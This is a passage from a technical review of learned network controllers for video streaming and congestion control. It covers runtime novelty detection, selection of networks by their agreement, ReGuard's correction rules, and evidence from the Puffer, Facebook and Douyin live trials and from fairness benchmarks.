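These shifts cover only part of what can be unfamiliar, because they all change the distribution of throughput. The novelty detector also measures only throughput, so it would not react to a video with unusual chunk sizes. Some of the shifts are also fairly simple. For example, two of the artificial sets follow exponential distributions, one with twice the average of the other.

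Detection also takes time because the fallback takes over only after three unfamiliar results in a row. Pensieve can make several decisions in the new conditions before then. This delay may be acceptable when a network changes for the rest of a session, but it is too long to prevent a stall caused by a single oversized chunk.

### How many alarms are correct

Suppose conditions are unfamiliar in 0.1% of decisions, and a detector raises an alarm in 90% of those cases and in 1% of familiar ones. In a million decisions:

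- 1,000 are in unfamiliar conditions, and the detector flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 are in familiar conditions, and the detector flags 9,990 of them.

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. There are 11.1 false alarms for each correct one, so using the detector improves overall performance only if a correct switch gains more than 11.1 times what a false one loses. A buffer-based rule that does almost as well as Pensieve in familiar conditions could easily meet this requirement, but a much weaker fallback might not.

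The harm from a false alarm also depends on how long the switch lasts. Rotman and colleagues describe no rule for returning to Pensieve. If a single alarm ended its use for the rest of the session, and each chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 38% of ordinary 48-chunk sessions (1 − 0.99⁴⁸) would switch to the fallback at some point.

Consecutive inputs share most of their history, so an unusual but harmless stretch of throughput can trigger several alarms in a row. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore reduces false alarms less than it would if the alarms were independent, in which case a 1% rate would fall to one in a million. An operator can measure the actual rate by running the detector on ordinary sessions without letting it switch to the fallback.

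### Choosing networks that agree

Disagreement between networks can also help select a controller before deployment. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, start from the idea that good decision rules are more alike than bad ones. They train many networks on the same task, varying only the random seed, and look for a group whose outputs agree over a whole range of inputs.

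For two networks N₁ and N₂ and a set of inputs Ψ, they define the disagreement as the smallest α for which

|N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ α for every x in Ψ

A solver takes two networks with a shared input and checks whether their outputs can differ by a given amount. Binary search then approximates α, the largest possible difference. Each network's score is its average α with all the others. The procedure removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

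Amir and colleagues trained more than 100 copies of Aurora and kept 16 that earned high rewards in training conditions. In training, Aurora's initial sending rate was 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's bandwidth. The new conditions combined a small packet buffer with an initial rate of up to eight times the bandwidth. At that maximum rate, the link can deliver only one packet in eight. Seven of the 16 copies could handle these conditions.

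The procedure removed all nine poor copies and kept three good ones, including the best. Three copies picked at random would all have been good only 6.25% of the time. The procedure also discarded four good copies, but this matters little to an operator who needs one. The procedure succeeded again on a second batch of Aurora copies that had been trained for longer.

Calculating the disagreement exactly, rather than estimating it, affected which copies were kept. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, the extended account of this work, replaces the solver with a quick gradient-based search. For 50 of the 120 pairs of Aurora copies, the search found less disagreement than the solver had, and one version of the selection procedure then kept a poor copy. Estimating the disagreement from 1,000 random inputs could also leave a poor copy in the final group.

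These results are compatible with the failure of policy disagreement in Pensieve if good policies can differ considerably. Rotman and colleagues only conjecture that they do in Pensieve, but the Aurora study measured the differences. Among the Aurora copies that the procedure eliminated, the average disagreement was 20.67 for pairs of good copies and 26.22 for pairs of poor ones. With Aurora's damping constant of 0.025, an action of 20.67 raises the sending rate by 52%, while an action of zero leaves it unchanged. Such differences only cause the selection procedure to discard some good candidates, but in a runtime alarm they would force the operator to accept either frequent false alarms or a less sensitive detector.

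### When the networks share an error

The selection procedure fails if enough networks make the same mistake. Suppose six of 16 networks choose the correct action, 0, for some input, and the other ten all choose −5. If they agree everywhere else, each correct network has a score of 10 × 5 / 15 = 3.33, and each wrong one has a score of 6 × 5 / 15 = 2. The first round removes four correct networks. The second removes the last two correct networks and one wrong one, leaving nine wrong networks that agree perfectly.

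Aurora's training could plausibly explain such an error, because its simulator lacked the noise that real packet processing adds. Copies with different random seeds would all be trained without this noise, and on a very short path they might all respond to it as they would to a long queue, by slowing down. Training some copies in a different simulator would test this better than adding more seeds.

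In the high-loss experiment, poor copies outnumbered good ones by nine to seven, so the procedure could succeed only because the poor copies differed enough from one another. This supports the assumption for that set of conditions. A result from Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, is less reassuring. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* compares all 560 groups of three from 16 networks on 10,000 random inputs. The group that disagreed least included a network that performed poorly in the new conditions. The solver-based procedure removed that network, but the result shows that close agreement on sampled inputs does not prove that every network in a group is good.

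### Correcting an action instead of switching

ReGuard also uses the damaging traces it finds to build protective rules. Hè and colleagues leave the policy's weights unchanged, whereas Canopy's developers built their properties into training. The rules are made as follows:

1. Run the controller and the reference on each damaging trace and record their states and actions.
2. Label each of the controller's states "back off", "push harder" or "abstain", depending on how its action compares with the reference's.
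3. Compare each input with its usual values, for example whether throughput is in the lowest tenth of values on ordinary traces.
4. Use a rule-learning program to find combinations of these conditions that imply a label.

Once deployed, ReGuard checks only the current input state. If no rule applies, the controller's action stands. For Sage, a rule raises or lowers the action by a fixed step. For Pensieve, the rules set a range of allowed bit rates, and the player uses the one the policy scores highest within that range. For Park, the rules similarly limit the choice of servers. The extra computation is small. With ReGuard, Sage needs at most about 5.0 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond control interval, compared with 4.1 milliseconds without it.

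ReGuard's rules match states like those in failures it has already found, rather than detecting unfamiliar conditions. They may not apply to a completely new kind of failure, which would leave the controller unprotected.

The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the performance gap on held-out traces from ReGuard's own search.

| Controller | Gap removed on discovered traces | Gap removed on ordinary traces | Largest increase on ordinary traces after retraining |
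|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 85.0% | 18.7% | 24.3% |
| Sage | 80.0% | 33.4% | about fifteenfold |
| Park | 79.1% | 36.1% | 81.1% |

The gains on ordinary traces are small in absolute terms because the gaps were already small. Sage's gap, for example, fell from 1.7% to about 1.1%. For an operator, the more important result is that the rules did not worsen average performance on ordinary traces.

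Hè and colleagues compared the rules with further training on damaging traces and with Genet's gradually harder training. The last column gives the worst result from these alternatives, so it shows that retraining can do serious harm, but not that it always did. Comparing the rules with the best retrained version of each controller would be a fairer test.

The rules often gave weaker protection on traces from other search methods. On traces from Indago, they removed only 22.1% of Pensieve's gap and 36.0% of Park's. For Sage, they removed 90.1% of the gap on traces from the 2019 method and 98.5% on traces from Genet.

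The researchers then searched for new failures in the protected controllers, relearned the rules from all the traces, and repeated this twice more. The gap the search found fell from 63.8% to 3.8% for Sage and from 33.5% to 2.4% for Park. For Pensieve, it fell from about 69,000 QoE points to about 17 (from 4.84 to 1.24 on a logarithmic scale). These results are encouraging, but each new search, like the first, has an unknown search error and could have missed larger gaps.

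A protective rule can also be wrong in conditions outside its training. One of Sage's rules makes it send more aggressively when packet loss has surged, delay is low, and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth. This makes sense on a radio link that loses packets at random. But a congested link with a very small buffer can produce the same pattern, because its queue overflows before delay builds up, and sending more aggressively there would cause more loss. An operator could test for this by running the protected controller on links with small buffers.

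### What a "risky" label shows about a state

ReGuard's rules depend on knowing which states are risky. Hè and colleagues define this with the formula

Risky(sₜ) = 1 exactly when J(reference; e) − J(controller; e) ≥ τ

Here sₜ is the state at step t, J is the total reward over the whole trace e, and τ is a threshold. The right-hand side doesn't depend on t, so if Pensieve makes three terrible decisions and 45 sensible ones in a session, and the total regret exceeds τ, the formula marks all 48 states as risky.

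The explanation accompanying the formula also requires the reference to do better from that same state. Hè and colleagues add that ReGuard abstains when the direction of the correction is unclear. These conditions would remove many false labels, but checking them requires running both algorithms from the same state. ReGuard can do this for Park by copying the simulator. For Sage, the reference algorithm, BBR, runs on a separate link with its own queue and history, so the two algorithms are usually in different states after the first few decisions. BBR's action at step t is therefore not direct evidence of what Sage should have done then.

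A better test would change one decision at a time. The analyst would run the controller twice from a copy of state sₜ, once with its own action and once with the corrected action, and let the controller make all later decisions in both runs. The difference in total reward would show the effect of the correction. This is practical for Pensieve and Park, which run in simulators, but much harder for Sage, which runs on a real Linux network stack.

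The measured reductions in the gap come from running the protected controllers on whole traces, so they do not depend on the labels being right. They show that the rules help on those traces, but not that each rule has identified a decision that caused the failure. An operator should therefore be cautious about reading the rules as explanations.

### Several controllers on one network

All these methods protect one controller at a time. Belter and Głąbowski argue that this is not enough for networks where several automated controllers share resources, because decisions that are acceptable separately can conflict. In one of their examples, one controller turns off equipment to save energy when demand is low, while another adds capacity because it predicts that demand will rise. Each may be working correctly in familiar conditions, so a novelty detector on either one would have nothing unusual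 to detect.

A decision can also become invalid after a monitor approves it. Suppose a monitor approves a plan to give 20 units of radio capacity to one group of users when 30 are available. A second later, an energy controller turns off 15 units, leaving too few for the plan. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision, such as the capacity available, and checking the decision again when one of them changes. They present this as a research direction. The open problems they list include experimental evaluation and the time needed for the checks, since some radio controllers act within milliseconds.

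ReGuard's rule for Sage may have a similar problem when several senders share a link. Hè and colleagues tested each sender on its own emulated link and left fairness between senders to future work. If ten protected Sage senders shared a congested link with a small buffer, the same surge in loss could trigger the rule in all ten, and each would then send faster.

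## Evidence from independent benchmarks and live networks

Most of the results so far come from simulators and emulated links, and many come from the controllers' designers. Independent benchmarks and trials on live networks test such results in other conditions, where they have often held only in part.

### Puffer's trial on real viewers

Researchers at Stanford University run Puffer, a free website that streams American television channels live. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare five ways of choosing bit rates. Each time a viewer opened the player, the site picked one of the five at random, without telling the viewer which.

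Random assignment matters because viewers' connections differ widely. If Pensieve had run only in March and a rival only in April, a difference in stalling could have come from the viewers or the programmes. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, and researchers can estimate statistically how large those differences are likely to be.

The main experiment covered about eight months of 2019 and 637,189 streams, with at least 2.5 years of video for each algorithm. The researchers measured picture quality by SSIM, a score for how closely the compressed picture matches the original.

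| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Hand-written planner with a learned predictor | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| MPC | Hand-written planner | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| BBA | Rule based on the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | Neural network | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC | More cautious version of MPC | 0.12% | 16.01 |

In its developers' emulated tests, Pensieve beat BBA, MPC and RobustMPC. It also stalled least when the Stanford team ran the algorithms in a similar emulator. With real viewers, it had the third-lowest stalling and the fourth-best picture quality.

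Some of these gaps are too small to trust. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. In this trial, the intervals for time stalled extend 13% to 21% either side of the average. If both extended 17%, Pensieve's interval would be 0.14% to 0.20%, overlapping BBA's at 0.16% to 0.22%. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft of the same study, found that the two were indistinguishable on stalls and that BBA had better picture quality. On connections slower than 6 Mbps, Pensieve stalled less than BBA but had considerably worse picture quality. The trial therefore shows that Pensieve's overall advantage disappeared, but it doesn't show that Pensieve performs badly.

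The intervals are wide because stalls are rare. Only 4% of streams stalled, for an average of 28 seconds each, so a few bad streams have a large effect on the total. Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of video per algorithm would not be enough to reliably detect a 20% difference in stalling. Pensieve's developers had claimed improvements of 12% to 25%, based on much shorter tests.

Even this trial's results changed before publication. The 2019 draft reported that viewers assigned to Fugu stayed 10% to 20% longer than others. The published version, which used more data and fixed bugs in the analysis software, reported a difference of 5% to 9%. That difference came entirely from viewers who watched for more than three hours.

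### Why the ranking changed

Several things changed between Pensieve's emulated tests and Puffer, so it is hard to attribute its weaker performance to any one of them. The Stanford team trained six new versions of Pensieve and picked the best after trying them on a few real networks. Their version used the average bit rate of each stream instead of the size of each chunk. It was also optimized for a high bit rate, while the trial scored picture quality. The other four algorithms received the quality score of every available chunk. Pensieve came second to BBA when the algorithms were ranked by bit rate.

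Pensieve's training traces might also have contributed to its poor performance, because their throughputs differed markedly from those of Puffer's viewers. The researchers therefore retrained Pensieve on traces from Puffer and ran another trial in January 2020. The new version did better than the old one but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Training on representative traces was therefore not enough for Pensieve to match them, at least when the traces were replayed in a simulator.

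Fugu's neural network predicts how long each possible chunk would take to arrive, and a hand-written planner uses the predictions to choose one. One copy of the network was trained on records of real Puffer downloads and another in an emulator that replayed recorded traces. On real viewers, the emulator-trained copy did far worse than every other algorithm in the trial. The two copies shared a design, so the difference in their performance must come from the training data.

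Training on a live service does not have to be continuous. The team retrained Fugu every day but kept a copy frozen in February 2019. According to *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024), daily retraining improved picture quality by only 0.17% and reduced time stalled by 4.17% over almost three years, compared with the frozen copy. Either conditions on Puffer changed little or the changes had little effect on the predictor. Yan and colleagues warn that viewers from an unfamiliar network could still make Fugu fail before anyone retrained it.

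### How a replayed trace can mislead

A simulator that replays traces delivers the recorded throughput whatever the controller requests. But that throughput depended partly on what the algorithm used during the recording requested. For example, small chunks can finish downloading before TCP reaches full speed.

Suppose a link carries 6 Mbps, but every download loses half a second while TCP speeds up. A cautious algorithm requests chunks encoded at 0.75 Mbps, each 3 megabits in size. Each chunk takes 0.5 + 3/6 = 1 second to download, so the trace records a throughput of 3 Mbps. An analyst then replays this trace to a controller that requests chunks encoded at 4.3 Mbps, each 17.2 megabits in size.

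| | In the simulator | On the real link |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 3.0 Mbps | 5.1 Mbps |
| Download time | 5.7 s | 3.4 s |
| Change in buffer per chunk | −1.7 s | +0.6 s |

The simulator predicts that the video will soon stall, but on the real link the buffer would grow. If the recording had come from an algorithm that requested large chunks, the simulator would instead overestimate the performance of a controller that requests small ones. Using more traces from the same algorithm would produce the same error.

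A randomised trial can reveal this bias. Puffer's five groups of viewers had similar connections, so an analyst can simulate Pensieve on the BBA group's traces and compare the result with the Pensieve group's actual performance. A large gap means the simulator is wrong.

*CausalSim* (2023) uses the same fact to correct the bias. It trains a model to separate each recorded throughput into a hidden network condition and the effect of the algorithm's choice. Because of random assignment, the hidden conditions should have the same distribution in every group, and the training enforces this. The model can then estimate the throughput that a different choice would have produced. In the example, it would have to learn the effect of the half-second delay from groups that requested chunks of different sizes. If no group requested large chunks, the model would have little data for estimating that effect.

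*Mowgli* (2025), a controller for video calls, learns from the logs of the algorithm it is meant to replace. This avoids experimenting on users during training, but the logs contain no outcomes for actions the old algorithm never took. The controller is therefore trained to be cautious about such actions.

### A larger trial at Facebook

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a bit-rate controller on more than 100,000 traces from Facebook's video service. They did not deploy the neural network itself. They noticed that its decisions were roughly linear in two inputs, so they fitted the formula

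target bit rate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × buffer + c

and had the player choose the highest available bit rate below the target. The trial is therefore direct evidence about a surrogate with three parameters and only indirect evidence about the network it imitates. In simulation, the formula's average stall rate was 0.8% worse than the neural network's, but its 95th percentile was 8.9% worse. The imitation was much less faithful in bad sessions than the average suggests.

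The week-long trial included more than 30 million sessions. Compared with Facebook's existing hand-written algorithm, the formula raised the average bit rate by 1.6% and lowered the stall rate by 0.4%. The bit-rate gain was statistically significant every day, with a 99% confidence interval above zero. The team charted the intervals for stalls but didn't state their endpoints. Yan and colleagues describe the change in stalls as no larger than statistical noise.

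The gains were larger on connections below 500 kbps, where the bit rate rose 5.9% and stalls fell 2.4%. But the trial covered only videos watched in web browsers, mostly on well-connected desktop and laptop computers. Mao, Chen and colleagues expected larger gains on mobile networks, which they had not tested.

The Facebook trial and Puffer's main experiment both date from 2019, so neither measures how current controllers perform. They are still evidence of how much a controller's advantage in simulation can shrink on a live network.

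### Congestion controllers that share a link

Other senders are a large part of a congestion controller's environment, but developers have often tested with just one. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) ran the published versions of three learned controllers, Orca, Sage and Astraea, against learned controllers and conventional algorithms. Astraea's training reward includes fairness. The experiments took 404 hours on emulated networks and covered 6,270 data flows, with five runs of each test.

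Most tests put two flows on a 100 Mbps link with minimum round-trip times of 20 to 200 milliseconds. The link's buffer held 0.2, 1 or 4 times the bandwidth-delay product, which is the amount of data in transit when the link is full and has no queue. At 100 Mbps and 80 milliseconds, the bandwidth-delay product is one megabyte. Other tests varied the link speed, added flows or sent one flow across three congested links.

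With the medium buffer, one of two competing Orca flows always got at least twice as much bandwidth as the other. Orca's behaviour against Cubic depended on the buffer size. With the smallest buffer, Orca took nearly all the bandwidth, and with the largest it got almost none if Cubic had started first. With the medium buffer and a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, the two shared the same link fairly when Cubic started first, but Orca dominated when Orca started first. Mazilu and colleagues suggest that Orca needs to observe the path while it is empty, which it cannot do once Cubic has filled the link.

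Giacomoni's earlier *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control* tested Orca and Aurora on links of 10 to 100 Mbps with the same three buffer sizes. With small buffers, Orca's aggressiveness could cause up to a thousand times as many retransmissions as Cubic had. Aurora performed poorly, particularly when several flows competed, and the 2025 study left it out.

The table compares failures of the other controllers with the conditions in which they had trained.

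| Controller | Where fairness broke down | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Several flows on one link | Outside: trained with one sender |
| Astraea | Both round-trip times at 160–200 ms | Outside: trained on 10–140 ms |
| Astraea | Link speeds below 40 Mbps | Outside: trained on 40–100 Mbps |
| Astraea | Large buffer, against Cubic, above 60 ms | Up to 140 ms, inside the trained delays |
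| Sage | Smallest buffer | Outside the trained buffer sizes |
| Sage | Flows with different round-trip times | Outside: no such examples |
| Sage | Medium and large buffers, against Cubic | Inside the trained buffer sizes |

Most of these failures occurred outside the training range, but the range did not always predict whether a controller would fail. Astraea remained fair when only one of two flows had a round-trip time beyond its training range. It also shared bandwidth reasonably well across three congested links, a layout that no learned controller in the study was trained on. Sage, however, lost most of its bandwidth to Cubic at buffer sizes it was trained on.

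Sage's developers reported that it shared a link fairly with Cubic. Mazilu and colleagues reproduced that result at the single setting the developers had used, but it did not hold at many others. They also found that the code supplied with Astraea turned on fair queuing, in which the network itself divides capacity between flows. Fair queuing may therefore partly explain the excellent sharing in Astraea's original tests. Without it, Astraea still shared capacity very well within its training range.

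Conventional algorithms also had failures. Cubic divided bandwidth unfairly between flows with different round-trip times, and version 3 of BBR took most of the bandwidth from Cubic when buffers were small or medium. With large buffers, two BBR flows shared bandwidth poorly because the second left its start-up phase too early. The researchers could trace that fault to a specific rule, but they could usually offer only plausible explanations for the learned controllers' failures.

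All the learned controllers in the study underperformed when bandwidth and delay changed during a run, but they performed well under packet loss that was not caused by congestion. Sage could handle ordinary random loss well and still lose 94% of its throughput on ReGuard's trace, because ReGuard searched for the most damaging pattern it could find.

### Language models as network controllers

Wu, Kang and colleagues propose in *Grounding large language models as generalizable policies in network control* (2025, revised 2026) that a language model's broad training could help it cope with unfamiliar networks. Their system, Trailblazer, converts network measurements into a form the model can process and replaces the model's text output with a choice of action. They then train the model further on records of other controllers' decisions.

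In simulated video streaming, they trained the model on American broadband traces and one standard test video. They created three unseen conditions:

- 100 artificial traces with a wider range of bandwidths and sharper fluctuations
- an artificial video with larger chunks
- the artificial traces and the artificial video together

Across these conditions, the model's average QoE was 6.5% to 33.2% higher than that of BBA, MPC and a controller trained with Genet. Its lead over the strongest alternative was 6.5%, down from 14.5% in familiar conditions. In the worst quarter of sessions, the model did better than the Genet controller by 12.5% to 28.6%, even though it had learned from that controller's decisions.

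The researchers chose both kinds of change tested here and ran the tests in Pensieve's simulator, without competing traffic, slow-start restart or traces from a different real network. The results support the claim that the model handles rougher bandwidth and larger chunks better than the other methods tested, but they are much weaker evidence about networks in general. Traces chosen by another team, or found by searching for conditions where the model does badly, would be a stronger test.

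The model did much worse when Wu and colleagues replaced its pretrained weights with random ones, so the pretraining helped. They conclude that pretraining gave the model knowledge useful for networking. It might instead have given the model a general ability to follow sequences. Pretraining a model on text without any networking content would help separate the two explanations.

They also ran a three-week trial on video calls in Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The trial used a different and much smaller language model to control congestion, so it does not test the video-streaming policy. A simple hand-written rule handled flows whose latest round-trip time was below 50 milliseconds, whose loss was below 5% and whose sending rate was above 95% of the requested rate. The language model handled the rest. The training data came from real phones on an emulated network, with settings matched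 to Douyin's own, so the trial mainly tested the move from emulation to a live service.

The combined system reduced the share of time stalled by a relative 0.92% compared with Douyin's existing algorithm, so a stall rate of 1% would fall to about 0.991%. Each system served more than 150,000 users, and the trial covered over 28,800 hours of video. Wu and colleagues report no confidence interval.

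Puffer's data suggest how wide such an interval might be. With about 2.6 years of video per algorithm, Puffer's intervals extended 13% to 21% either side of the average. Precision improves with the square root of the amount of data, so narrowing them to 1% either side would take roughly 170 to 440 times as much video. Stalls in Douyin's calls may vary less than on Puffer, but without an interval nobody can tell whether a 0.92% reduction is more than chance. The projected reduction of 3,145 hours of stalling a day is uncertain for the same reason, because it extends the trial result to the whole platform.

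Douyin randomly sent flows to six servers, three for each system, so a slightly better connection at one server could also be mistaken for a better algorithm. Running the old algorithm on all six servers for a week beforehand would show how much the two sets differ when they run the same algorithm.

### What a live trial can and cannot show

A randomised live trial estimates a controller's average effect on the people it served at the time. It needs no model of the network, because the competing traffic, the timers and the viewers who leave early are all real. Applying the result to another population requires further argument. Puffer, for instance, used one server in a university data centre and did not work on iPhones.

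Trial results can also be a poor guide to full deployment when the two groups share links. Suppose an aggressive controller takes 90 Mbps of a 100 Mbps link and leaves 10 Mbps for a conventional flow. Its measured throughput is nine times higher because it takes bandwidth from the other flow. Once every sender uses the new controller, two flows on that link can average only 50 Mbps each. Orca's results against Cubic with small buffers show that this is a realistic concern.

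Detecting rare failures usually takes far more sessions than measuring average effects. If a failure happens independently in one session in 100,000, a trial needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one, by the 3/n bound for clean records. Puffer assigned 47,819 sessions to Pensieve in its main experiment, so the chance that they included such a failure was at most 38%.

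A single failure also does not show that the new controller caused it. Suppose the old algorithm fails in 1 of every 100,000 sessions and the new controller fails in 2. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level would need about 2.4 million sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many of the sessions came from the same people.

A trial as large as Facebook's would include enough sessions for rare failures to occur, but its averages could still hide them. If half of 30 million sessions used the new controller, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would occur about 150 times. If each failure stalled the video for a minute, the average stall time would rise by 0.0006 seconds per session. The average Puffer stream stalled for about 1.1 seconds, so the rise would be less than 0.1%, far too small to notice. To find those 150 sessions,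 analysts would have to search the logs for a defined failure, such as one found earlier by adversarial search.
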